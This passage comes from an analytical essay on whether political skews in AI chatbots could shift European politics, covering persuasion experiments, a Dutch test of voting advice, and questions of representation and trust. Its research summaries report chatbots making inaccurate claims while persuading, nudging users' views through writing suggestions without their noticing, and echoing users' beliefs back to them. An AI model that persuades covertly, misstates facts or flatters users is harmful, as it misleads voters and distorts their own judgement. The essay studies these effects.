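The farm worker also goes without any help the model could have given. Chatbots can explain a benefit decision, draft an objection to a planning application or turn a complaint into a persuasive letter to a member of parliament. Graduates may need this help less because they can often do these things themselves, but they are more than twice as likely as people with little schooling to use chatbots.

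Low use could also affect later models, because developers can train them on ratings and conversations, which come only from people who use the product. If 30 per cent of adults have a high level of education, 45 per cent a medium level and 25 per cent a low level, Eurostat's rates of use imply that 46 per cent of users have a high level and 17 per cent a low level. If every user rated the same number of answers, highly educated people's share of the ratings would be about one and a half times their share of the adult population.

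It is uncertain whether training on user ratings would strengthen a political skew. Most ratings concern code, homework or recipes, and developers decide how to use them. Ratings also contain little political information if people mainly reward clear or polite answers. The effect would be strongest if users gave a thumbs-up to answers they agreed with, because the model would then move towards its existing users' views and give everyone else less reason to start using it.

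Eurostat's survey offers little evidence that people avoid AI tools for political reasons. Among non-users, 64 per cent said they didn't need them, 14 per cent were unsure how to use them, 9 per cent hadn't heard of them and 7 per cent had privacy or security concerns. Low use among under-represented groups is therefore more likely to reflect their work, age and skills than any objection to a model's values.

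### Models that someone tells to persuade

The largest experiments on political influence tested models instructed to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

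The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points. In the first of the three experiments, GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41 per cent, more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message, which implies that the conversation moved opinions by about 10 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of that effect, or about 4 points, remained.

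Tailoring arguments to a participant's initial opinion, and in some versions their age, gender and party, made models only 0.43 points more persuasive. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence helped much more, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

A skew could influence readers through facts as well as opinions. A model that never states a view on a wealth tax may still give four arguments for it and one against. Across the persuasion strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each additional factual claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. If this held for ordinary answers, three extra claims on one side would move a reader by about 1 point. That estimate is probably too high, because it comes from conversations in which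 the model pursued a goal throughout.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates during national election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that roughly a third of the initial shift remained weeks later. The Polish data are valuable because most persuasion research comes from English-speaking countries, but one Polish election can't show whether graduates and production workers react differently.

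In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, although Lin and colleagues had told both to be truthful. A skew could therefore appear in the quality of the help each side receives. A conservative voter who asks for the best arguments for a conservative party may get them, but with more mistakes than a left-wing voter would get in arguments for a left-wing party.

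Models can argue well for positions that their own answers don't favour. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote political messages that worked roughly as well as those by professional consultants, and often better on right-leaning issues. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots argued for immigration, a culturally left position, and against the minimum wage, an economically right one. On immigration, their average effect on yes-or-no questions was 0.203, compared with 0.135 for a video of a human advocate. The video lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, so the comparison favours the chatbots.

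Deliberate persuasion is a separate risk from a value skew. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 to 9 points by selecting the most persuasive replies, and a model of that size can run on a laptop. A radical right party could use such a model as easily as a green party could, whatever the model answers in a questionnaire. The experiments suggest how much influence is possible when people give a model their attention. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew the AI would try to persuade them, so results in real campaigns could differ.

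### Influence that nobody asked for

Experiments with writing assistants more closely resemble an unprompted skew, because the assistant suggests wording without arguing with the user. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggested phrases from a version of GPT-3 set to favour one side. Those who received the suggestions were more likely to support the favoured side in their posts, and a survey afterwards found that their views had shifted the same way.

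Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two experiments with 2,582 people on more political subjects, including the death penalty. Attitudes again moved towards the suggestions, and warning people about the bias didn't prevent the shift. One possible reason is that people tend to regard a sentence they have just written as their own opinion, even if it came from a machine.

These assistants were much more one-sided than a commercial product is likely to be. Their effect shows that people can absorb an opinion without noticing, but not how much they would absorb from a slightly skewed assistant. The effect on social groups is also unclear. Office workers and students write far more with such tools than production workers, so most of the influence would fall on people whose views are already fairly close to those of the models.

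*Hidden Persuaders*, by Yujin Potter and colleagues, tested the effect of models' own leanings on voters. In 2024, 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates over five exchanges with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, none of which had been told to support either candidate. The Democratic candidate's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

This is the most direct evidence that an unprompted lean can affect voting intentions. But the researchers chose the topic and arranged a conversation that many participants would never have started. The models are also old, the choice was between two well-known candidates, and intentions after a short chat may not last until election day. In a European multiparty system, a similar lean might move a social democratic voter to the greens, which would hardly change the balance between the two sides of the cultural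 cleavage.

As a rough calculation, if 10 per cent of adults discuss public affairs with a chatbot, each moves 2 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and 40 per cent of that change lasts, average opinion moves by 0.1 × 2 × 0.4, or 0.08 points. An effect of that size from a single conversation per person would be politically negligible. Years of daily use might have a larger effect, or people might stop responding after the first few exchanges. The experiments lasted minutes, with follow-ups after a few weeks, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

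### Voting advice

Language models could influence an election most directly when voters ask them which party to vote for. In October 2025, about a week before a Dutch parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority published a test of four chatbots. The authority gave them the kind of political preferences that users enter in established Dutch voting-advice tools, and compared the chatbots' advice with the parties that matched those preferences.

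The chatbots' top recommendation was either the radical right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA in 56 per cent of cases, and for one chatbot in more than 80 per cent. The two parties together won about 30 per cent of the vote. The Christian democratic CDA won nearly 12 per cent but was almost never the top recommendation, even when the preferences matched its positions exactly.

The test found a pull towards both ends of the party system rather than a general push to the left. Chatbots tended to recommend GroenLinks–PvdA to people with progressive preferences and the PVV to people with conservative ones. A chatbot can do this without leaning left or right on average. Suppose five parties are at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and voters are spread evenly along it. Good advice would recommend each party to 20 per cent of voters. A chatbot that recommends the party at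 1 to everyone below 5 and the party at 9 to everyone above 5 recommends each to half the voters. The average recommended position is still 5, but the three parties in between are never recommended.

The parties' fame may be part of the cause. If the training text discusses the PVV far more often than the CDA, a model that recognises conservative views may recommend the best-known party that holds them. Parties at the two ends of the Dutch system are also easier to tell apart than those in between. The authority tested the models' advice rather than their training, so these explanations are guesses.

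Such advice would serve voters on one side of a cleavage worse than those on the other. Many regular churchgoers might choose the CDA, so a chatbot that leaves it out could send some of them to the radical right instead. The same chatbot would probably give a secular graduate with green views a sensible recommendation.

*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) examines how ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot answered neutral questions, such as "Who should I vote for", before the 2024 European Parliament election. The researchers asked the questions in the main languages of Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. ChatGPT mentioned radical right parties and politicians far more often than if it had treated all party families equally. Some evidence also suggested that models over-represented the Greens. Both chatbots refused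 some questions.

Mentions of a party count equally whether the answer praises it or warns against it. The study also had only 128 European answers from the chatbots, or about 13 for each chatbot in each country. Still, attention can help a party, and these results go against the simple expectation that a model whose answers resemble a green voter's will leave out the radical right. The share of German voters to whom Gemini recommended the AfD was twice the share who had chosen it, which also goes against that expectation.

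The political effect of a chatbot's value skew seems to depend on the task. When a user lists their opinions and asks which party fits them, the model's information about the parties can matter more than how it would answer a survey. The skew is more likely to have an effect earlier, when someone asks what a policy would do and forms an opinion from the reply.

### Unequal representation

A skew could also influence politics through the people who make decisions. Even before chatbots existed, European research had found that governments respond more to some groups than others. *Not Just Money* (Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer, 2021) compared what Germans in different occupations wanted with what their governments did between 1980 and 2013. When the groups disagreed, policy was much more likely to follow the preferences of people in higher-status occupations.

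Politicians' backgrounds are one possible reason. In *Diploma Democracy* (2017), Mark Bovens and Anchrit Wille argue that graduates dominate parliaments, governments, parties and campaign groups in six Western European countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark. People without degrees hold noticeably different views on subjects such as immigration and European integration, and few of them are present when graduates discuss these subjects.

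People don't always share the opinions of others from the same social background, and an elected graduate may listen carefully to constituents. Comparing opinions with policy also can't establish that governments acted because better-off people wanted something, since both could have been responding to the same economic problem. But chance can't easily explain why policy so often matches the preferences of better-off people when social groups disagree.

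A language model could add to the imbalance when an official uses it as a second opinion. Suppose an official drafting a fuel tax has a 40 per cent chance of overlooking a serious objection from less educated rural residents. If an assistant is just as likely to overlook it, but for unrelated reasons, the chance that both miss it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If the assistant misses exactly the same objections as the official, the chance stays at 40 per cent. A model whose outlook resembles a graduate's is most likely to miss the objections that graduates already miss. Synthetic polling could repeat the same error in results that look like survey data.

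The effect may differ between the two political dimensions. Models' answers generally favour redistribution. Poorer people have more to gain from it, and Elsässer and colleagues' results suggest that governments give it too little weight. If a model's answers drew a finance ministry's attention to low-income households, they might slightly correct the imbalance. On gender, gay rights and climate policy, the answers would more often repeat views already common among highly educated decision-makers.

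The skew could also have political effects through drafting. If an assistant summarises 5,000 responses to a public consultation, the summary depends on which complaints it treats as serious and which it groups together. A rambling letter about a closed bus route may get less weight than a well-organised submission from an environmental group. The same tools could also help the letter's writer produce an equally well-organised submission. Which effect is larger would depend on who uses the tools, and at present the environmental group is more likely to use them.

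These effects are plausible but not established. Researchers could test them by giving officials the same file with and without an AI assistant, then counting how many objections from each social group appear in the resulting proposals. Comparing policies before and after ministries adopted such tools would provide much weaker evidence, because governments, crises and public opinion change at the same time.

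### Distrust and the choice of chatbot

A skew may have a political effect without changing people's views, by leading them to conclude that the technology favors the other side. In a 2025 American study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 people judge models' answers to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats tended to see a slant to the left, and Republicans saw a stronger one. When the researchers prompted models for more neutral answers, Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

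Politicians have begun to accuse language models of political bias. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told American agencies to buy only models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Such accusations could reduce trust in the models among people who have never seen a biased answer, much as complaints about the press can reduce trust in news. They could also lead developers to change their models, which makes the accusations politically useful even if no one switches chatbots.

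In the Reuters Institute's survey, 20 per cent of people trusted news from AI chatbots, including 44 per cent of users and 17 per cent of non-users. Experience may have increased users' trust, or trusting people may have been more willing to try the chatbots. Only about one person in ten uses chatbots for news, so the overall figure mostly reflects the opinion of people who don't. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* found that trust was similar in Denmark and Romania despite the difference in use, so low use in a country does not reliably indicate distrust.

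The same survey provides no evidence that the right avoids chatbots. Sixteen per cent of people who placed themselves very far left used them for news every week, as did 15 per cent of those who placed themselves very far right. Both shares are well above the average of 10 per cent, probably because people at the extremes are more interested in news. But respondents placed themselves on a single left-right scale, so these figures can't show whether culturally conservative workers with left-wing economic views avoid chatbots.

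Users could also sort themselves by politics, as newspaper readers do, with conservatives on one chatbot and progressives on another. So far, the chatbots differ less politically than their reputations suggest. Grok, whose developer promised a less "woke" model, agreed with the German Greens about as often as its rivals did. A conservative who switches to Grok may feel better represented without reading very different answers. The models could diverge quickly, though, because further training can move a model left or right.

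If people chose chatbots closer to their own politics, the skew of any single model would matter less. But voters on opposite sides of a cleavage would then share fewer facts than if they all used the same chatbot, even a slightly skewed one. To find out whether Europeans are sorting themselves this way, researchers would have to survey people about which chatbot they use, along with their party, education and occupation.

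### Reasons to expect little harm, or some good

Because chatbots adapt to users who reveal their views, people with under-represented views may notice little of the skew if they state those views clearly. But an adaptable model can also repeat people's views back to them, and The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* identifies the reinforcement of existing beliefs as a risk. If models agreed with everyone, they would push no group towards the GAL end, but they might make each side of the cultural divide more certain. There is therefore a partial trade-off between limiting the effects of a skew and limiting how much a model flatters its users.

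Chatbots may also inform people who get little from newspapers and party programmes. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 30 per cent of those who used chatbots for news did so to make it easier to understand, and in Austria this was the most common use. Thirty-three per cent used them to translate news into their preferred language, which can help recent immigrants. Gemini's advice to German voters improved the match between their opinions and their party most among those with little formal education. A slightly skewed explanation may be much better than none for a voter who would otherwise guess.

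This benefit is limited mainly because the people who use chatbots for news mostly follow it closely already. Chatbots also send few readers to other sources. Across 27 markets, 9 per cent of all respondents used chatbots for news and 4 per cent of all respondents always or often clicked through to the original article, so most users did not do so often. Those who did click through were more likely than search engine users to say they wanted to verify the story.

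Alternatives to chatbots are skewed too. Damião and colleagues found that search engines gave even more prominence to the radical right than chatbots did. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, radical right names appeared more often than those of all other party families combined. Hardly anyone who stops using a chatbot turns to a neutral source, so a fair estimate of a chatbot's effect would compare its users with similar people who searched the web, read a tabloid or asked a relative.

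Conversations with a model might moderate extreme views. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Lin and colleagues also found that voters with strong party loyalties could come to see an opposing candidate more favourably.

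In both cases the researchers had told the model to argue against the person's view. A chatbot that follows the user's lead may not do this, and the Dutch test shows that a chatbot asked for voting advice can send moderate voters to the extremes. A model that leans to one side can also moderate voters unevenly. If a model at 3 on the ten-point GAL–TAN scale draws everyone a tenth of the way towards itself, a voter at 0 moves to 0.3 and a voter at 10 moves to 9.3. Both become less extreme and the distance between them shrinks, but the TAN voter moves more than twice as far.
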